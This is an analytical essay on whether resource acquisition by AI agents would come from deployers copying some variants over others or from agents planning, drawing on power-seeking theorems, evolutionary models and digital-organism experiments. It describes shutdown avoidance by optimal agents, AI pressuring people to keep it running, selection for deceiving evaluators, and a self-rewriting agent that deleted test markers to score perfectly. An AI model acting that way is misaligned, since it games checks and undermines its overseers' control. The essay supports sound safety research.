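# Evidence that would distinguish selection from optimization as the cause of resource acquisition by AI

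## Two explanations of why AI systems might accumulate resources

An AI system acquires resources when it gains computing power, money, access, data, or human attention and labour beyond what people gave it. AI safety researchers study this behaviour because systems with enough resources might gain power over people. There are two main accounts of how it could become common. In one, a single system pursuing a goal works out that a resource would help and acquires it. In the other, some variants of a system happen to gather more resources than others, without anyone working out that this would be useful. People copy those variants more often, and eventually most systems in use gather resources.

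A hypothetical firm runs 1,000 AI agents, programs built on language models that do jobs such as repairing software with little supervision. Between January and December, the average agent's monthly spending on rented computing power rises from $100 to $200. The number of agents is the same, and nobody at the firm told them to spend more.

Every agent may have discovered during the year that its jobs finish sooner on more machines, and found ways to rent them. In that case, each agent's own bill has doubled. This is optimization-driven acquisition, in which a single system acquires a resource because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing.

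A different year could produce identical accounts. Suppose that in January 900 of the agents spend $50 a month and the other 100 spend $550, because someone once added an instruction to run every test on many machines at once. The heavy spenders close more jobs. The firm's managers look at closed jobs and never at the bills, so they retire 200 frugal agents and replace them with copies of heavy spenders. By December 700 agents spend $50 and 300 spend $550. The average is again $200, but no agent has increased its spending. This is selection-driven acquisition, in which the behaviour becomes common because the variants that show it leave more copies.

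The managers here are the deployers, the people who decide which systems to run, copy, keep or retire. A variant's copying rate is the number of successors or new deployments it leaves in a given period. The remedy depends on why the agents acquire resources. If the cause is which agents were copied, the firm could consider each agent's rental bill along with its count of closed jobs when choosing which to copy. If the cause is the agents' own planning, that may have little effect, and the firm has to change their goals or their access to the rental market. Both causes can operate in one fleet, since managers may well prefer to copy the agents that plan best.

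### Instrumental convergence

The argument that AI systems will plan to acquire resources is older than language models. Omohundro (2008) assumed only that a goal-seeking system considers the consequences of its possible actions and takes those it believes most likely to meet its goals. He argued that almost any such system will develop the same intermediate aims, which he called the basic AI drives. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) includes among them self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore develops subgoals of acquiring more of both, without anyone having to program it to value money.

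The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended it alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Together, the theses would let an observer predict something about a capable system without knowing its goal. In the imagined fleet, an agent that repairs billing software and an agent that translates manuals have different goals, but both could benefit from more machines.

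### The power-seeking theorems

This argument is informal, and critics suspected that it relied on picturing machines as people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to replace it with proofs. The paper uses a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies the action for each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in total reward, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The theorems therefore assume that the agent acts optimally, that its world is finite, and that it can always see which state it is in, and deployed systems rarely satisfy any of these assumptions.

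Power, in the theorems, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The formal version averages over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects from state s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the credit for starting in s, and the factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. States that offer more options then have more power. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

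The claim that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open rests on counting the ways to assign a fixed set of values to outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can either die at once to a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple, and a utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible assignments, and an outcome that requires survival is best in the other four. The general theorems show that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, while staying active leaves many long-run outcomes possible.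 An agent that maximizes long-run average reward will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies which weigh the distant future heavily will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also construct a small environment in which the move toward less power is usually optimal. One move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but under random rewards the second move is optimal two times out of three. They caution that the paper does not prove that a real superintelligent system would seek power.

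The 2022 paper does not assume optimality and requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable. A procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes A to a larger set B if, whenever a setting leads it to favour A, relabelling the setting in a fixed way makes it favour B. If there are n such relabellings, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead the procedure to favour B as to favour A. At the start of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible moves, and a procedure that greedily takes the most rewarding one can be retargeted away from any single move in four ways.

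A procedure that picks its first move at random also qualifies, since four of the five moves lie in the larger set, but one that always makes the same move does not. An agent can therefore "tend to seek power" in the theorems' sense without representing power, or anything else, as a means to an end. Calling a case of acquisition optimization-driven requires evidence of planning, which means evidence that the system treats the resource as a means to a goal and changes its behaviour when the goal or the means changes.

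Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to predict when AI systems will begin to seek power. They consider reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the game's first room, whatever reward the experimenter attaches to the items outside, so rewards cannot retarget it toward the rest of the level. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, probably can be retargeted. From this they infer that agents will begin to seek power in the real world once training methods become capable enough. They argue that the agents of 2022 did not pose this risk because they could not learn the long sequences of actions required. They describe part of their argument as speculation, including the idea that different rewards would train different internal goals into a system.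 They exempt systems whose decisions cannot be retargeted and systems whose interests match those of humans.

The philosopher David Thorstad denies that results of this kind show what real systems will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he first splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too.

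Thorstad's objection to the counting is more damaging, if it is right. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but that is no reason to think a slightly different upbringing would have produced one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts multiplies the criminal permutations without making the person more likely to be a criminal. Thorstad also imagines designers who replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states from which there is no return. By the theorems' count, most reward functions would then favour entering it. Either this is an easy fix for the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland amounts to much the same thing as shutdown, in which case counting states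 was a poor guide to begin with.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although the question of interest is what will happen given the choices those designers will make. Thorstad draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased toward, among other things, leaving less to chance and preserving its present desires. Thorstad reports that these biases also include keeping options open, but not acquiring resources.

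This dispute has limited bearing on the imagined fleet. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he grants that most humanlike agents pursue some money some of the time. Agents that rent a few extra machines fall far short of the behaviour he doubts. His objection to counting permutations applies at any scale, but the theorists had already partly conceded it. Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They still argue that someone with no other information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorems' conditions, and that rewards without bad side incentives may be hard to write. The later framework models the training process, but it still counts reward settings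 without weighing how likely a developer is to choose each one. Only observation can show how training distributes goals over actual systems, because the mathematics doesn't settle it.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The selection explanation assumes nothing about an AI system's goals. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and different variants must propagate at different rates (differential fitness). Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three.

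On variation, he expects many agents rather than one dominant system, since armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their agents accordingly. Some firms will instruct their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous firms will tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The retention condition is easy to meet because developers copy models outright, adjust existing ones, or train new ones to imitate old ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The result is a lineage, a line of systems linked by copying, adaptation or inherited instructions, though nothing in it resembles biological reproduction. Fitness differs because some systems find more users than others. He also argues that an AI embedded in daily operations, and therefore inconvenient to remove, will last longer than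 one that is easy to deactivate.

Hendrycks treats resource gathering as one of several traits that could raise an AI agent's fitness. He argues that an agent with more influence and resources does its creator's work better and so is adopted more widely. It might also use its influence to pressure people into keeping it. He calls such traits selfish, but in a sense that does not require selfish intent. The lancet liver fluke, for example, has no malice or idea of its own reproductive success, yet it drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Many of the agents in his scenarios do scheme, but his argument covers agents whether or not they plan, and selection could well be why planners become common.

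Even if all three of Hendrycks's conditions hold, they don't establish the claim in his paper's title. They guarantee that heritable differences affecting copying will produce some selection, but they don't determine how strong it is or which traits it favours. Resource gathering spreads only if the systems that do it leave more copies, and deployers who notice the expense may retire those systems first. Whether deployers can domesticate AI systems in this way, as farmers did cattle, is disputed. Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could suspend the competition that selection depends on, and he labels his story of how selection might play out fictional and speculative. Much of the rest of his support comes from analogies. In one of them, Chrome spread by attracting users with features that rival browsers later imitated, while Internet Explorer, which was slow and increasingly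 incompatible with the web, died out.

### Contrasting predictions

Stated as pure cases, the two mechanisms lead to different expectations about what an observer would find.

| | Selection-driven acquisition | Optimization-driven acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour appears first | In population averages: the mix of variants shifts while each variant behaves as before | In single systems, including systems that nobody has copied |
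| Whether single systems plan | Not necessary; a habit, a default setting or an inherited instruction is enough | Necessary; the system treats the resource as a means and loses interest when it stops being one |
| Dependence on copying rates | Growth stops if all variants leave equally many successors | Growth continues with copying frozen |
| Sensitivity to deployers' choices | High: a change in what deployers copy or retire redirects the trend | Low while goals and opportunities stay the same; deployers matter through the goals and permissions they set |
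| Response to a new environment | Old habits persist, even where they are useless, until copying removes them | Behaviour adjusts within a single system's run, toward whatever now serves the goal |
| Speed of onset | Gradual, over generations of copying (Hendrycks) | Sudden, once systems are capable enough to find and carry out such plans (Turner and Tadepalli) |

Speed is the easiest of these rows to misread, because calendar time doesn't show how many generations have passed. Hendrycks stresses that the pace of evolution depends on the number of generations, and he thinks AI systems could one day go through several generations in minutes. A jump that looks sudden on a monthly chart might therefore be the result of gradual copying over many generations. An observer would have to plot the trait twice, once against generations and once against capability.

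The first appearance of the behaviour is also ambiguous evidence. Under selection, a system must already spend heavily before managers can copy it, so a single case fits either explanation. The same behaviour in many unrelated lineages points more toward optimization. But Hendrycks also expects selection to produce convergent evolution, as when eyes and teeth arose independently in separate branches of life, so an observer would want to know whether the behaviour appeared before copying could have had an effect.

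The copying row compares variants because a growing number of copies is weak evidence of selection by itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* lists self-replication as something a planning system might do on purpose, to protect against the loss of any one copy. If variants that gather resources multiply at the same rate as variants that don't, selection has contributed nothing to the trend, however many copies there are.

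Thorstad's doubts are relevant again to the deployer row. If designers can reliably give systems goals that provide no reason to acquire resources, then optimization-driven acquisition also responds to human choices, but those choices come earlier, during training rather than when deciding which agents to keep.

Reinforcement learning complicates the contrast between selection and optimization because training also selects, strengthening behaviour that earned reward and letting the rest fade. Thorstad cites an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. By the environment row, this looks like a leftover habit, which would indicate selection, yet it appeared in a single system with no deployer choosing among copies. The agent could also have been competently pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Telling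 these explanations apart requires a close look at particular training runs, which comes later, in the discussion of agents that took resources during training and testing.

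## Measuring how much of a change comes from copying

The two imagined fleets finished the year with the same average bill, so the average can't show why spending rose. But if we know which January agent each December agent descends from, we can divide the rise into two parts. One part comes from copying some agents more than others, and the rest comes from agents differing from their own predecessors. Biologists call the formula for this the Price equation, after George Price. It isn't specific to genes, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* describes it as covering learning and culture too.

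### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by comparing a population before a round of copying with the population after it. Each agent in the later population traces back to a parent in the earlier one. An agent that simply keeps running counts as its own successor, and an agent that managers retire leaves none. If developers build one system out of two older ones, each parent gets a fractional credit. Five quantities describe each parent:

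- q, its share of the earlier population
- z, its score on the trait of interest
- w, its copying rate
- q′, the share of the later population that descends from it
- z′, the average score of its successors

Writing w̄ for the average copying rate, q′ = q × w / w̄. A variant that leaves copies at exactly the average rate therefore keeps its share. The change in the average score is the later average minus the earlier one, with each sum running over all parents:

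Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Adding and subtracting Σ q′z leaves the total unchanged, but it allows the pieces to regroup:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The sum on the left is the selection term. It keeps every score at the parent's value and lets only the shares move. The sum on the right is the transmission term, which collects the differences between parents and their successors. Substituting for q′ gives the form that most textbooks print, where Δz is z′ − z:

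Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (w × Δz) / w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copying rate and score, meaning the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high scorers tend to leave more copies.

Suppose 100 agents each have a score for acquisitiveness, the fraction of test jobs on which the agent takes more computing power than the job needs. Eighty agents score 0.2 and leave one copy each. The other 20 score 0.6 and leave three copies each. The average score starts at 0.28. The next generation has 140 agents, 80 scoring 0.2 and 60 scoring 0.6, so the average rises to 0.371. Every copy matches its parent, so the transmission term is zero and the whole rise of 0.091 comes from selection. Dividing the covariance of copies left (w) and score (z) by the average number of copies gives the same result. The average of w × z is 0.52 and the product of the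 averages is 1.4 × 0.28 = 0.392, so the covariance is 0.128, which divided by 1.4 is 0.091.

Now suppose the copies of the 20 acquisitive agents score 0.7 rather than 0.6. They make up 60 of the 140 agents in the new population, and each scores 0.1 higher than its parent, so transmission adds 0.043 to the average, bringing it to 0.414.

In each imagined fleet, one term accounts for the entire $100 rise in average monthly spending. In the fleet where managers copied the heavy spenders, that group's share went from 10 to 30 percent. Heavy spenders cost $500 a month more than the others, so the selection term is 0.2 × $500 = $100. In the fleet where every agent doubled its own bill, no group's share changed, so the transmission term is $100.

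Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, rewrites the selection term as the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating copying to the trait. If all agents spend the same, or if spending has no relation to copying, selection contributes nothing. This also limits how far selection can raise the average. If the 100 agents and their faithful copies keep leaving one and three successors each, the average climbs to 0.477 and then 0.548, but it can never pass 0.6, because no agent scores higher. If a fleet's average bill exceeds the highest bill that any agent had at the start, transmission must account for part of the rise.

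The equation covers only one round. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that averages are not enough to extend it to the next round, which depends on the full distribution of scores. If all 140 agents in the second generation scored exactly 0.371, the average would be the same, but managers would have no variants to choose between and the next selection term would be zero.

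Economists have long used a similar method to divide the growth of an industry's productivity into a within-firm part, from firms that improve, and a between-firm part, from productive firms gaining market share. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank 2026) traces the Price equation and several such methods to the same algebra. One is the demographer Kitagawa's method for comparing death rates in two populations, which separates the effect of age structure from that of mortality at each age. Another is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, developed by economists to measure how much of a wage gap between two groups remains after accounting for factors such as education.

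### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is true of any two populations, whatever happened between them, and some critics think this makes it useless. Nowak and Highfield call it a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replies that analysis of variance is also just a rearrangement, and statisticians still find it very useful. Gardner argues that the equation is meant to define selection rather than to predict anything. That seems right, but it means an observer can conclude from a large selection term only that high scorers left more copies, not why they did.

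Even the sizes of the two terms depend on what is held fixed. Frank stresses in a later paper that a split like this is pure description until that is specified. In the version of the example where copies score 0.7, the total rise is 0.134. Faithful copying would have produced a rise of 0.091. If all agents had left equally many successors, the rise would have been 0.020, because a fifth of the lineages improved by 0.1. The remaining 0.023 arises only when the copies both score better and are more numerous.

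The usual form of the equation counts this remainder as transmission. The form in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* counts it as selection, which makes selection 0.114 and transmission 0.020. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats the choice as partly a matter of taste. But the second form is more useful for deciding whether to freeze copying, because its transmission term is the rise that would still occur under a freeze, provided the agents behaved as they did before.

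The terms can also cancel each other out. If engineers had reduced each copy of an acquisitive agent from 0.6 to about 0.39, the average would have stayed at 0.28 even though managers still favoured acquisitive agents three to one. A flat average is therefore weak evidence that selection is absent.

A bigger problem is that the transmission term includes every cause of change other than differences in copying. Agents may have worked out that more machines would help, but the developer may also have retrained the model, an engineer may have changed a default setting, or the price of machines may have moved. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* has the same problem with human contributors, who deliberately rework what they inherit. If several people in a row edit an article in the same direction, the trait changes even though nobody copies one version more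 than another. So a large transmission term in a fleet of agents doesn't establish that any agent planned anything.

The answer also depends on what an observer counts as a generation. Suppose the firm makes two candidates for each new copy of an acquisitive agent, one scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0.7, and deploys only the higher scorer. An observer who sees only deployed agents will attribute the extra 0.043 to transmission, while one who sees all the candidates will attribute it to selection, because the candidates average 0.6, the same as their parents. Both are correct. Frank notes that the equation is recursive, which lets biologists use it to study selection at several levels at once. Much of AI development consists of trying many versions and discarding most of them out of public view, so public records of released systems will probably understate selection.

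The selection term can also include the effects of planning. If managers copy an agent that acquired more machines by planning, and its copies behave exactly as it does, the whole rise in the fleet's average counts as selection. The same would be true if the agent had followed a crude instruction. The equation can't separate these cases because it only uses scores and copies.

An observer therefore needs planning evidence from single systems as well. Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four possibilities.

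| | Strong planning evidence | Weak planning evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large selection term | Deployers are copying planners, and both mechanisms may be at work. Freezing copying would show how much each adds | Selection-driven acquisition. A habit, default setting or inherited instruction is spreading |
| Small selection term | Optimization-driven acquisition, if the agents' own increases follow their goals | Probably neither. Retraining, redesign, new defaults and cheaper machines are the likely causes |

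The condition in the lower left cell is necessary because a new default may have caused an agent's larger bill even if the agent can plan. Evidence of planning therefore has to concern the increase the observer is trying to explain.

### Chance and accompanying traits

Two things can produce a large selection term even when acquiring resources does nothing to win an agent more copies.

One is luck. If managers chose which agents to copy by lottery, some variants would still end up with more copies than others, which biologists call random drift. If a lottery picks the parent of each of 14 successors in a fleet of ten agents with the same mix as before, eight scoring 0.2 and two scoring 0.6, the two acquisitive agents will win six or more of the 14 places about 4 percent of the time. Six places are enough to reproduce the rise from 0.28 to 0.371. Someone monitoring 25 such fleets should expect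 to see this about once, even if no manager favors acquisitive agents. In a fleet of 100 agents with the same mix and 140 successors, the chance of a rise at least this large is below one in a million.

But the number of agents can be misleading, because deployers often copy AI systems in bulk. If one manager created all 60 acquisitive copies in one afternoon, the observer has a sample of one decision, and the manager may have had any number of reasons for it. Gardner removes chance from the definition of selection by using each parent's expected number of successors, averaged over all the ways the round could have gone. Nobody can observe that average directly, so an observer would need many populations, or many decisions by people who weren't influencing each other, and would check whether the selection term usually has the same sign.

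The other false positive is a trait that spreads only because it occurs together with a favored one. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, using the example of a child's toy in which balls drop through a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they are all green. The toy produces selection of green balls, but the selection is for small size, since painting a large ball green would not help it through.

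Similarly, the 20 acquisitive agents might all run on a newer and more capable language model, and managers might copy them because they write better code. The selection term for acquisitiveness would still be 0.091, and copying would still have spread the behaviour and raised the firm's bills. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agents were copied more because they acquired resources, which is what Hendrycks's argument about fitness requires.

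The distinction matters when the firm tries to fix the problem. If managers like the newer model for its coding ability, the firm can cap spending without making the agents less popular. If the agents close more jobs because they have extra machines, a cap will reduce the number of jobs they close, and managers will have a reason to get around it. The firm could find out by capping a random selection of the newer agents and checking whether managers copy them as often as before. When nobody can run the experiment, the usual substitute is a regression on both model version and spending, but it fails if every agent on the newer model is also a heavy spender.

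### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

In all these examples, successors resemble their parents. AI systems that design their own successors might break this resemblance in a single generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models selection in that case. The model places programs on an infinitely branching tree, where each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on its own code. Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this allocation is the program's fitness, so a lineage grows by getting computing power from people.

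Harris declines to attribute intentions to the programs and treats the successors a program proposes as a mechanical fact about it. The model therefore can't distinguish a program that designs resource-hungry successors for a reason from one that does so by accident. It covers the selection term and what happens when the transmission term is large, but not planning.

Harris starts by using fitness as the trait in the Price equation. If successors always match their parents, the change in average fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Self-design removes this guarantee because the transmission term can be large and negative. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, which is less fit than its parent, and average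 fitness falls toward zero.

Long-run success depends instead on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the geometric average, over many generations, of the mean fitness of a program's descendants. Suppose one lineage alternately triples, when managers look only at closed jobs, and shrinks to a third of its size, when someone notices the bills. Its exponent is 1. A second lineage that grows by 10 percent every round has an exponent of 1.1 and will eventually make up almost the whole population, even though the first grows much faster every other round. Someone who measured the selection term in a single round could therefore conclude that expensive agents are taking over when their share is shrinking over the long run.

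Harris restores the guarantee of improvement with two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Average fitness then converges to the highest level that any sequence of designs could reach. Without the upper limit, a large part of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness.

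His result about deception relies on both assumptions and some others. He assumes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from genuine capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He also assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Total fitness can reach its maximum only if both contributions do, so the population ends up as capable as it can be, with whatever level of deception adds most to fitness. In Sober's terms this is selection for deception, because the deception itself brings in computing power.

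The proof uses only one fact about deception, which is that it adds to fitness. It would work equally well for resource acquisition if deployers rewarded acquisitive systems more than equally capable systems that were not acquisitive. Whether deployers do this is an empirical question that the model does not address.

Harris tentatively recommends allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement. He thinks this could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though it would not stop reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The recommendation looks less helpful against resource acquisition, because managers in the imagined firm already used an objective measure, the number of closed jobs, which favoured heavy spenders because it did not count spending.

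These theorems rest on simplifying assumptions that limit their use as forecasts. Harris's programs don't communicate, don't change their designs in response to rivals or to people, and never combine code from two lineages. Adding capability and deception together is also a strong simplification. If deployers retire any system they catch deceiving them, the payoff from deception depends on how well a system hides it, and more capable systems can presumably hide it better.

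### Lo and Zhao on the speed of adaptation

Copying and learning also run at different speeds, and this might help an observer who lacks complete lineage records. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mechanisms in a model where individuals choose between two actions. In each generation the environment rewards one action, everyone who chose it reproduces, and everyone else leaves no offspring. If the environment rewards action *a* with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when each member chooses *a* with that same probability, because a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. A lineage that chooses *a* with some other probability f loses growth, and the expected loss per generation, in logarithms, is

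p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change the environment by raising p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest are still adapted to the old environment. Under Darwinian evolution, the majority's behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, the majority learns, closing a fraction λ of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, the majority also generates variants of its behaviour, and an outside evaluator picks the best one before learning begins.

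The table gives the number of generations needed to reduce the population's lost growth to a given fraction of its starting value, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories. Learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation. The agent-directed population tries one variant each time, which can close up to half the gap.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
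| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Darwinian evolution needs about 125 generations to remove the first 90 percent of the loss and only 20 more to get down to 1 percent, because the favoured lineage has to become common before it can affect the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. When the favoured lineage is very rare, the expected time grows like log(1/q₀)/Δ, where q₀ is its starting share and Δ is its growth advantage per generation. Δ is about 0.081 here, so each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds roughly 28 generations. If the starting share is zero, Darwinian adaptation never happens. The Lamarckian and agent-directed times stay bounded however rare the favoured behaviour is at the start, because the majority can improve without being replaced.

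Lo and Zhao derive the penalty to compare speeds, but it could also be used to test for copying. An observer could find several firms where heavy-spending agents started out as one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand, and record how long the behaviour took to become common in each. If copying is responsible, each tenfold drop in the starting share should lengthen the delay by a similar amount. If the agents are learning or searching, the starting share should matter much less. The firms would need similar copying rules, since the behaviour will spread quickly in a firm that copies aggressively, even if it starts out rare.

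Fast change alone would be weak evidence against copying. With these numbers, the ranking of the mechanisms is only guaranteed when learning closes at least about 8 percent of the gap per generation. When learning closes 1 percent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach the 1 percent mark, longer than the Darwinian one takes. Generations can also be short. A firm that replaces its agents every night would get through 145 generations in five months.

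The model is otherwise quite restrictive. It has two lineages and no mutation, so no new behaviour can arise by accident. Learning always moves in the right direction, and the evaluator always identifies the best variant. Real fleets also mix all three mechanisms. Like the Price equation, the test only separates copying from everything else. A short delay is therefore not a sign of planning, and neither is a large transmission term, since retraining the whole fleet could also produce a short delay.

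Lo and Zhao relax the assumption about the evaluator in one extension, where learning and search both use a slightly wrong target. The agents approach the wrong target as quickly as they would the right one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. The population can still recover if some lineage has kept the right behaviour and people or circumstances select on real outcomes, but recovery is slow when the error is small. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.60, the correct lineage's growth advantage is about a sixteenth of what it was when the environment first changed.

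In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions persist. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on. Agents that rewrite themselves to maximize the number of jobs they close could come to spend heavily in the same way. The whole fleet's bills would then rise within a few generations, and the selection term between deployed agents would be small, even if no agent had treated computing power as a means to anything.

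## Digital organisms that compete for resources without planning

Records of which agents were copied can't show whether the agents also planned. There is little doubt on this point for the populations of small computer programs that artificial life researchers use to study evolution. These programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time and memory. Many are short enough for a person to read every instruction and see that the program never compares possible courses of action. If such programs come to hold more of a resource, the cause is variation and copying, so these experiments give an idea of what resource acquisition looks like when selection alone drives it.

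### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program for it, the 80-instruction "ancestor", which calculates its own length, requests a block of memory of that length, copies itself there and starts again. Tierra's operating system gives each program a virtual processor and runs the processors in turn for short slices of time. When memory is about 80 percent full, the system begins deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program that makes errors moves up, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early. The first deletions come after about 400,000 executed instructions, when the ancestor has multiplied into about 375 programs.

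Programs vary because the system randomly flips bits, roughly one somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions it executes and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce a parasite by turning the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so a parasite can use the copying routine of any host within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions away. Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions executed.

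These parasites harm their hosts only by competing with them, but the hyper-parasites that evolved later gain processor time directly. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This is resource acquisition in the full sense, since the hyper-parasite now benefits from a processor that the system assigned to another program. It requires only a jump to a different address and a repeat of the self-measurement step, neither of which involves estimating what a second processor is worth.

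The parasites have no model of the resource, which is easiest to see when they fail. If hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copying routine but keep calling it. Each failed call counts as an error and moves the parasite up the deletion queue. The hosts recover as the parasites die, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Ray turned mutation off for these trials, so only the numbers of each type changed. Over one complete cycle, the Price equation would show almost no net change even though differences in copying drove the whole process, so an observer would have to measure while one type was spreading.

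Ray's longer account, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, compares eight mutation rates in runs of 500 million instructions. The population often died out when mutations hit every program, or every second program, in each generation. Among the rates that avoided this risk, programs improved fastest when mutations hit one in four, and more slowly at each lower rate.

In these runs every program received the same slice of processor time, which favours short programs. The shortest to evolve had 22 instructions and needed 146 cycles to make a copy, while the ancestor's first copy took 839. Competition for processor time had therefore led programs to copy themselves in fewer cycles rather than to take a larger share of it. Selection will favour taking more of a resource only where that leaves more copies than using less of it per copy. This happened in another run, of 15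 billion instructions, in which Ray found a program that had doubled its share of processor time.

The rule for allocating processor time determines which strategy succeeds. Standish reports in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* that when longer programs received more time, programs grew quickly until one filled more than half of the memory. According to *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009), a program that large kills the entire population the next time it requests memory. The programs could not foresee this, and growth had been an advantage at every earlier step. The reversal from shrinking to growing also fits the prediction that selection-driven trends are sensitive to deployers' choices, because the experimenter changed the allocation rule but not the programs.

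### Avida

Tierra inspired a second system, Avida, which researchers at Caltech created in 1993. As *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* explains, Avida gives each program a basic share of processor time in proportion to its length, so that long programs are at no disadvantage. Programs get extra time if they perform logical computations on random numbers. Researchers decide which computations earn extra time, but they don't tell any program how to do them.

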